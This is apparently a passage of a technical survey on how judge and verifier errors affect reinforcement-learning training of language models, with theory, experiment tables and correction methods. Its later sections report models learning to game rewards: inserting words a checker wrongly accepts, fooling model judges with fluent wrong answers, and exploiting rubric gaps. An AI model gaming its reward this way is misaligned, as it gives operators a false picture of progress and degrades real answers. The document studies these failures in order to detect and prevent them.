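Teams with little time for review tend to check the outputs that the judge flagged. In the example, reviewers of all 670 flagged outputs would correctly find that 27% were bad. But they would know only about the faults the judge had caught, so its miss rate would appear to be 0% instead of 10%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive result on an initial test get the definitive test, the share of cases that the initial test catches and its false-alarm rate both look too high.

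A judge whose flags are reliable can still miss many cases, and checking only the flags won't reveal them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, but the remote advertisements it missed were concentrated, with 69% of them in four groups.

To estimate the miss rate, people must also check a random sample of the passed outputs. The Begg and Greenes method, described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, assumes that among outputs with the same verdict, the unchecked ones contain the same share of faults as the checked ones. If reviewers checked 467 of the 9,330 passed outputs, about 5%, they would expect to find one fault. Scaling this up to all 9,330 gives the correct total of about 20 missed faults and a miss rate of 10%.

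With so few faults to find, however, the estimated miss rate depends heavily on chance. The reviewers would find none about 37% of the time and conclude that the judge missed nothing. If they found three, they would estimate a miss rate of 25%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports the same weakness in medical studies with few missed cases.

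## Errors the model cannot exploit: slower learning and lower accuracy

A single false alarm can make GRPO train a model against a good answer. Suppose the model gives two good answers and two bad ones to the same question, and the judge wrongly flags the second good answer. The advantages should be +1, +1, −1 and −1, but they become about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then discourages the second good answer as strongly as each bad one, and discourages the bad ones less than it should.

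Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of groups, but errors tied to particular questions don't, because the judge repeats them every time those questions come up. These repeated errors can do lasting harm even if the model never learns to exploit them.

### How random errors weaken the training signal

If the judge's errors are random, the average rewards of good and bad answers differ by Youden's index, J = 1 − m − a. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In a large group, the average advantage of a good answer therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

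J ÷ σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = 1 − a − Jp

In this formula, p is the share of the model's answers that are bad and q is the share that the judge passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the gap and used it to work out how p changes during training:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each update. The product p(1 − p) is squared because two effects each contribute one factor of it. The model can compare good and bad answers only if it produces both, and an update moves a probability near 0 or 1 less than it moves one near 1/2.

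Everything after the minus sign is positive except J, so the sign of J determines the direction of training:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero, however noisy the judge is.
- If J is zero, the share drifts at random and training teaches nothing.
- If J is below zero, the share rises until nearly every answer is bad.

The one exception is a question the model never answers well, for which p stays at 1 because the judge has no good answer to reward.

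The two MATH-500 checkers that Cai and colleagues measured, a rule and a language model, show how much noise slows learning. The table gives the advantage gap for both checkers, for a perfect judge, and for a hypothetical version of the language model that raises no false alarms.

| Judge | J | Gap when 50% of answers are bad | Gap when 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.05 |
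| Rule | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.83 |
| Language model | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Language model without false alarms | 0.66 | 1.41 | 8.18 |

When half the answers are bad, learning speed is almost proportional to J, so at a J of 0.5 the language model needs about twice as many steps as it would with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues give this doubling as a general rule for that J. But when only 1% of answers are bad, the language model needs more than seven times as many steps, and even the rule needs three and a half times as many.

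False alarms cause this late slowdown. When nearly every answer is good, a perfect judge gives nearly every answer a 1, so σ is tiny, and dividing by σ gives the rare bad answer a very large negative advantage. A judge with false alarms also flags some good answers at random, so σ never falls below √(a(1 − a)) and the bad answers get a much smaller negative advantage.

The share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false alarms, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any. With false alarms, cutting that share to a hundredth of its current level takes 100 times as much training instead of 10 times. Missed faults don't have this effect, because they become rarer as bad answers do.

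### Testing the theory on code

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Each result below is an average of five runs, measured on separate problems after 1,410 training steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of these separate problems.

| J | Missed faults | False alarms | Problems solved |
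|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As expected from the theory, training improved the model when J was above zero, the value for a judge at chance, and harmed it when J was below zero. A judge only slightly worse than chance destroyed the model's ability to solve these problems. When J was positive, lower values gave smaller gains, so for a fixed amount of training, slower learning also means a worse model. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisier judges would eventually catch up.

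At a J of 0.3, missed faults did more damage than false alarms. This is consistent with false alarms slowing learning late in training, because this model was still far from that stage, with 87% of its answers bad at the start. At that share, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 for the judge with only false alarms and 0.68 for the judge with only missed faults. If the judge never misses a fault, every answer it passes is good. If it passes 70% of bad answers and good answers are rare, most of the answers it passes are bad. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, as used here, because many groups contain no pass. When most answers are good, the judge with only false alarms has the smaller gap.

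This may also explain why other experiments disagree about which error is worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false alarms and 46.8% with 10% missed faults. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false alarms lowered accuracy faster than missed faults in two small Qwen2.5 models. Those models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that small models can mostly solve after training, so most answers were probably good for much of the run.

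The GSM8K experiment also tested whether extra compute can make up for a noisy judge, by increasing the number of answers per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and the returns diminished sharply. This is evidence against adding compute as a remedy. It is weaker evidence against the equation, which predicts the effect of more training steps and already assumes many answers per question.

### When J is not enough

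Two judges with the same J can train very different models if their errors are grouped differently. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. Qwen3 8B wrote 16 programs per problem. One set-up inverted the results for all 16 programs at once with a given probability, while another inverted the results for each program separately.

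Inverting whole groups did little harm at moderate rates. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average late score stayed within 1 point of clean training, which scored 0.890. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a real loss of more than a point is possible. At 30%, the loss was about 2 points. The best score in each run dropped by about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%.

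Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability x, the average advantage is 1 − 2x times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as x is below one half. At one half, J is zero, yet the model still improved from 0.487 to a best score of 0.599. Some of that gain probably came from a separate penalty for answers without a code block, which the researchers left intact.

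Separate inversions lowered the best score more than whole-group inversions did. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with separate inversions and 0.891 with whole-group inversions, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The comparison includes only two runs with separate inversions, but GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern.

Groups in which all 16 programs are right may explain this. Inverting every verdict in such a group gives every program a 0, so the model learns nothing from it. Inverting each verdict separately with 10% probability marks at least one correct program wrong in 81% of such groups. If only one is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of about −3.9, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

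Errors from real checkers fall between these two cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question, where 0 means no connection. Some of that correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between questions. A checker that rejects one way of writing an answer will reject it wherever it appears in the 16 responses. If every correct answer in the group is written that way, and the checker also rejects the wrong ones, the model learns nothing from the group, but it isn't trained toward wrong answers either.

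When AI judges replaced the tests, training reached 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion weights, close to the clean result of 0.900, but only 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. The run with the smaller judge peaked early and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

The effect of errors also depends on the model being trained. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. The equation cannot explain this difference because the only property of the model it includes is the share of bad answers. Lv and colleagues also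 used an older training algorithm, PPO, instead of GRPO.

When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual verdicts, the loss in final accuracy varied even more between models, from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Their set-up probably made the noise more harmful, because they trained for a fixed time without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with flipped verdicts by about 6 points.

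El Mansouri and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting from its original version, which changes the theory's prediction. Training settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards. A noisy judge weakens that push, so the model settles at a lower accuracy and more training doesn't help. The size of this effect depends on the penalty's weight. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy and a judge with m and a both at 25%, their formula puts the final accuracy at about 74% with a penalty weight of 1, while a perfect judge would take the model close to 100%. With a weight of 0.1, both judges would take it above 99.9%.

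Noise can also damage skills that the training doesn't target. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai and colleagues' experiments with uncorrected noise, Llama 3.2 3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. An operator who tests only the trained task would miss this drop.

Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should teach nothing, but in one well-known experiment they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The original explanation, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, is that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.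 On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and reports gains in other model families too. Gao (2026) argues in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* that subtracting the random-reward score from the correct-reward score gives a biased measure of what the reward contributes. A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the judge is good.

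### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

A judge with a wrong reference answer to a question always flags correct answers and passes answers that share the reference's mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies the case where the wrong references are mistakes the model tends to make. A judge without references could err in the same way if it shared the model's misconceptions.

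The researchers took apparently wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems and removed those that turned out to be right, which left 12,769 problems with wrong references. They then trained the same model with GRPO on different mixtures of right and wrong references. Compared with clean training, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model trained only on wrong references did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

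These errors are worse than random ones at the same average rate, as the formula for J shows. On a question with a wrong reference, the judge flags every good answer, so a is 1 and J is −m. If half the model's bad answers match the reference, J is −0.5. Suppose 10% of questions are like this and the judge is perfect on the rest. The average J is then 0.85, and an operator who measured it would expect only slightly slower learning. But on the affected questions, every pass through the data pushes the model away from the right answer, so longer training makes it more likely to give wrong answers.

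Zhu and Kang observed that, during training, the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong references than from the right ones, because it was already likely to give those wrong answers. Its answers also became less varied and up to 24% shorter.

The harm can last because the model stops producing some correct answers altogether. Zhu and Kang measured how many problems the model could solve at least once in several attempts. After training on wrong references, it solved up to 6.1% fewer than before, even though its first attempts had improved. If correct answers disappear, a better judge can't easily restore them later, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces.

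Accuracy did not collapse even when every reference was wrong, although it did in Rad and colleagues' run with a J of −0.1. The wrong references were plausible answers to particular problems, so the model still had to reason and present its answer properly to match them, whereas random flips that favour bad programs can reward any kind of failure. This probably explains why the results differed, though nobody has tested it directly. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, accuracy fell 7% to 28% below the untrained model's. The theory doesn't explain this fall, because almost no answer matches a random number and J is therefore close to zero on such questions.

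Ordinary human mistakes have similar effects in larger models. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 62% had errors. They corrected these and trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion weights, on each version separately. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy on a corrected test by 5.7% to 12.1%.

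### Tests that let wrong programs through

Incomplete software tests also repeat the same errors, but they did far less damage in a direct comparison. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight coding model on 250 MBPP problems. One version got its rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from an expanded set of about 105 per problem. The training was otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps for each version.

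The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two versions differed by 0.20 points. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. Results were similar for two other small models.

Part of the explanation is that many of the apparent missed faults were not real. In the first model's runs, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Zhang examined all of them and found that only 47.6% were wrong. The others failed for reasons that don't count as bugs.

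The real missed faults also did less harm than a wrong reference would. A wrong reference makes the judge flag right answers, while a test suite with gaps still passes them and only fails to penalise some wrong programs. If a suite passes every right program and half the wrong ones, J for that problem is 0.5, so training still favours right programs on average.

The models also didn't learn to exploit gaps in the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong held steady from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by contrast, models learned to produce errors that the checks missed, and accuracy stalled or collapsed. Zhang's models were small and the runs short, so a stronger model might still learn to exploit weak tests.

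### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator knows m and a, the training software can adjust for them. Backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − m) ÷ (1 − a − m)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. For the language model on MATH-500, a pass becomes about 1.32 and a flag about −0.67. A good answer then averages exactly 1 and a bad one exactly 0, as with a perfect judge. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, and it magnifies the noise in each one. At a J of 0.1, it makes the difference between a pass and a flag ten times as large.

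Standard GRPO cancels the correction. Subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by either using Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with a perfect judge.

In Dr. GRPO, if the correction uses the same error rates for every question, it only divides every advantage by J. This strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. An operator could get much the same effect by weakening the penalty and taking larger steps.

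El Mansouri and colleagues first tested the correction with Dr. GRPO and random flips at known rates. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K for the first two models and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, for the others.

| Model | J | True rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
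| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The correction helped in every case but usually recovered only part of the loss. With real reward models, whose error rates had to be estimated, it added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 on programming problems. The largest gain came with AceMath-7B-RM, whose errors are mostly false alarms.

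Some of these gains may be due to chance. The researchers also tried the backward correction alone in standard GRPO, where they argue it should change nothing. But with one reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, which suggests that equivalent runs can differ by almost 4 points.

Estimating the error rates also requires labelled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K, about 1,500 problems with known answers, and made half of the answers wrong by changing their numbers. According to their bound, this is enough data to estimate J to within about 18% to 24%, provided the altered answers are as hard to spot as real mistakes.

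Cai and colleagues' forward correction changes how strongly each verdict affects training, and it needs only the false-alarm rate, a. One weighting that works is a for each passed answer and −(1 − a) for each flagged answer. A good answer then averages zero and a bad one averages −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, so on average training pushes down only bad answers. The miss rate affects the strength of that push but not its direction. Gupta and Joshi report that the system can estimate a during training by sending about 10% of the rule's flags to a small language model for a second opinion. When false alarms depended on the format of the answer, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone.

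Corrections based on average error rates work less well when the errors have a pattern. In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), a model trained with noise correction scored 72.4% when the two kinds of error were equally common and slightly less, 71.3%, when two judges made correlated errors.

Wrong references caused a much larger loss of accuracy. With half of the references wrong, the forward correction did not beat ordinary GRPO on every test, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. It and four other variants of GRPO all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data. On the uncorrected database queries, the forward correction left accuracy 5.1% to 16.3% below training on the corrected examples, and one model did much worse with it than without it. A correction that uses one average error rate treats every question alike, so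 it can't reverse the direction of training on questions where J is negative, and only fixing the references did that in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

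## Errors the model learns to exploit: plateau and collapse

A missed fault is exploitable if the judge passes a recognisable kind of bad output that training can teach the model to produce more often. Unlike the errors in the previous section, which stayed roughly constant as the model changed, exploitable errors become more common, because every pass makes the model more likely to produce similar output again. A judge that misses 2% of bad answers at the start can miss nearly all of them a few hundred training steps later, even though the judge hasn't changed.

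### How a rare missed fault spreads

Suppose a judge passes any answer that contains a certain phrase and otherwise makes no mistakes. The phrase appears in one of every 50 bad answers, so the miss rate is 2%. On a hard question, the model gives eight wrong answers, and one contains the phrase. The judge passes that one and flags the rest. Under GRPO, the passed answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so training makes the phrase more likely. The judge then passes more bad answers. If the phrase reaches 90% of bad answers, the miss rate is 90%. The growth stops when nearly every answer passes, because answers with equal rewards all get an advantage of zero.

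Hard questions speed this up, because when the model can already answer a question well, its good answers also earn a reward of 1 and the phrase gives little extra advantage.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of growth with an equation from population genetics. The equation predicts how a behaviour will spread during reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much advantage it earned under the reward. Using both gave better predictions than using the starting frequency alone. The model's developers fitted the equation's one constant to a single run, then compared its predictions with the results of 318 runs.

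### Two accepted words with different results

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues built exploitable errors into a checker. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check exactly, so they always knew the true accuracy. Each run used a checker with one kind of error. The table shows how many new problems the trained models solved on a single attempt.

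| The checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of problems at the sampling setting used in training. When sampling was less random, they solved 53.3% and 28.3%, so some of the gains from training may come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

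When answers containing "Certainly" passed, the models learned to open with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Soon almost every answer contained the word and passed, so right and wrong answers earned the same reward and learning stalled. Accepting near misses had the same effect, and the miss rate was close to 100% by about step 50. When answers containing "python" passed, the models learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output.

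The plateau did much less lasting damage than the collapse. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems at least once, almost as many as after clean training (91.0%). The model trained with "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training. A better judge could still find good answers to reward from the first model, but hardly any from the second.

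### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To explain why one word stalled training and the other ruined it, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of each pattern before training. The initial frequency is the share of the model's outputs that contain the pattern. The conditional advantage is the average advantage those outputs would get from a perfect judge:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain pattern t

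A\* is the advantage calculated from correct verdicts. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, a pattern found only in the two right answers has a conditional advantage of +1, and a pattern found in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0. A positive value means the pattern tends to accompany right answers.

The researchers then chose 51 three-word phrases and trained a separate OLMo model for each, with a checker that passed any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

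| Accepted phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied good answers spread and led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at first. Common phrases that accompanied bad answers led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which appears in the instructions, the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases that accompanied bad answers did little harm. Correct answers earned the same reward and were more common, so they probably spread first and displaced those phrases.

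A model can exploit a checker's error only if its outputs trigger that error. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so a checker that wrongly accepted the word trained it as well as a checker without the error. Being larger did not protect OLMo3-32B, which showed the same plateaus and collapse as the smaller models.

Models can also learn to avoid systematic false alarms, usually with less damage. When the checker flagged every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and then its arithmetic improved. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language-identification software.

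### Why Youden's index fails here

The checker that accepts "python" never flags a correct answer, so its false-alarm rate is 0 and its Youden's index is 1 − m, which can't fall below zero. According to the equation from Rad and colleagues, training with such a checker should at worst leave accuracy unchanged, yet accuracy fell to 0.6%. The equation assumes that the miss rate stays fixed and that all bad answers are alike. Here, the miss rate rose during training, and the bad answers that passed were of a kind that displaced the good ones.

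Measuring the index before training doesn't help, because a rare pattern barely affects it. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it passed only near misses that were slightly too high or only those that were slightly too low. This checker made fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it were worse, probably because a one-sided error steadily pushes answers in one direction.

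A judge that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous than one that makes it only sometimes. When the checker passed wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earns an average reward of 0.5 and a right answer earns 1, so the models still gain by being right. If the checker always makes the error, both earn 1. When the checker made the error 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

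The researchers also tested replacing the faulty checker with an exact one on some training steps. Using the exact checker on one step in 10 mostly turned a plateau into a delay, but only slightly slowed the collapse. Using it on every second step stopped the collapse. In most cases, the models kept using the pattern that the faulty checker accepted and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then passed every answer, which gave the models no signal to learn from, so all the useful learning came from the steps with the exact checker.

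### Fluent wrong answers that a model judge accepts

Language models used as judges have unintended blind spots. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges pass empty answers and that models in training have collapsed into producing them. Empty answers are easy to spot, as was the gibberish that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, but answers that exploit a judge can also look ordinary.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The study covers 12 pairings of a model with a judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. In a problem about three children's pictures, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that Randy drew 5, Peter 8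 and Quincy 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, passed this solution with a score of 0.82.

The table shows some of the pairings after 150 steps. The last two columns come from 200 problems that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Judge | Wrong training answers passed | Test answers passed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% → 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
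| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 27% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% → 76% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 27% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| 0.5B | Correct labels | – | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% → 54% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Correct labels | – | – | 61% → 65% |

Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it passed 80% of right answers at the start. At that cut-off, the 3B judge's Youden's index was about 0.54 for the smaller model. If the judge's errors were random, progress would be slower but steady. But in steps 101 to 150, the judge's miss rate averaged 86%, so its index could be no higher than 0.14.

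On a larger test of 500 problems, training with correct labels raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. No judge produced a clear gain for that model, so its failure to improve was due to the judges. For the 0.5B model, correct labels added only 2.2 points, and the interval included zero. Its failure to improve therefore can't be attributed to the judges, although several of them made it clearly worse.

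Accuracy during training was misleading. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the smaller model's randomly sampled answers to the test problems were 13 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only 0.4 points. The model was more often giving the answers that were already its most likely. Training on correct labels had a similar early effect, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model was exploiting the judge's errors, but an operator could easily mistake it for learning.

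Stronger judges reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Within each family of judges, the larger one passed fewer wrong answers by the end. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the table shows for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion weights. The judge's AUC before training was a better one. Its rank correlation with how far the model eventually fooled the judge was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14.

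The 12 pairs are too few to separate this explanation from another, that the gap in ability between judge and model matters most. One comparison contradicts the second explanation, because the 0.5B model exploited the 3B judge 2.6 times sooner than the 1.5B model exploited the 7B judge, even though the first pair had the wider gap. Wang also tested only small models on one task, with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first.

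### When the judge works from a rubric

A model trained with a rubric can exploit both the judge's mistakes in applying the criteria and gaps in the criteria themselves. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

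Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages are shares of new credits only, so they don't mean the weak judge was wrong about 65% of everything it approved. As the share rose, less and less of the apparent progress was real. Models with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same rise under the weak medical judge. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step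 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The cases of wrongly given credit fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires an answer about iron tablets to warn of stomach problems and suggest taking the tablets with food.

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The judge credits an answer that gives the warning but leaves out the food.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The answer says only to "take care with the tablets", and the judge assumes that this covers the warning.
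- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer discusses side effects in general, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The model mostly produced more of the kinds of answers that judges already got wrong, rather than finding new kinds of errors to exploit.

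**A warning signal from the model itself.** Running a panel at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers per question. Then they calculate how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

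The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model writes much the same without the rubric as with it, which suggests that the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The weak judge's own reward kept rising to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and the gap measures closeness to the rubric, not the rubric's quality.

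Even a good judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is bad. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

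The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics. Overall quality fell about half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, but even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can give high scores to answers with flaws the rubric doesn't penalize.

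### Making the reward harder to exploit

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random part of each rubric at every step before computing the reward. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare those answers. The judge already grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

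On average, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies each answer's lead over its group by 1 − f, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Any benefit must therefore come from the noise that dropout adds. Before that division, the variance of this noise is

f(1 − f) × sum of (weight × difference from the group's average verdict)² over all criteria

The noise is largest when an answer leads its group because of one heavily weighted criterion, and small when it is slightly better on many criteria. Dropout should therefore slow the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion more than it slows general improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

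They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The scores below are Claude's ratings of the 8-billion-parameter model on test questions from a different source than the training questions.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
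| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across all model sizes, the gains from dropout late in training reached 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. On medical questions, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score (31.2%) than dropout averaged late in training (30.1%). But finding that peak requires a trusted check, because GPT-4o-mini's score was still rising at that point.

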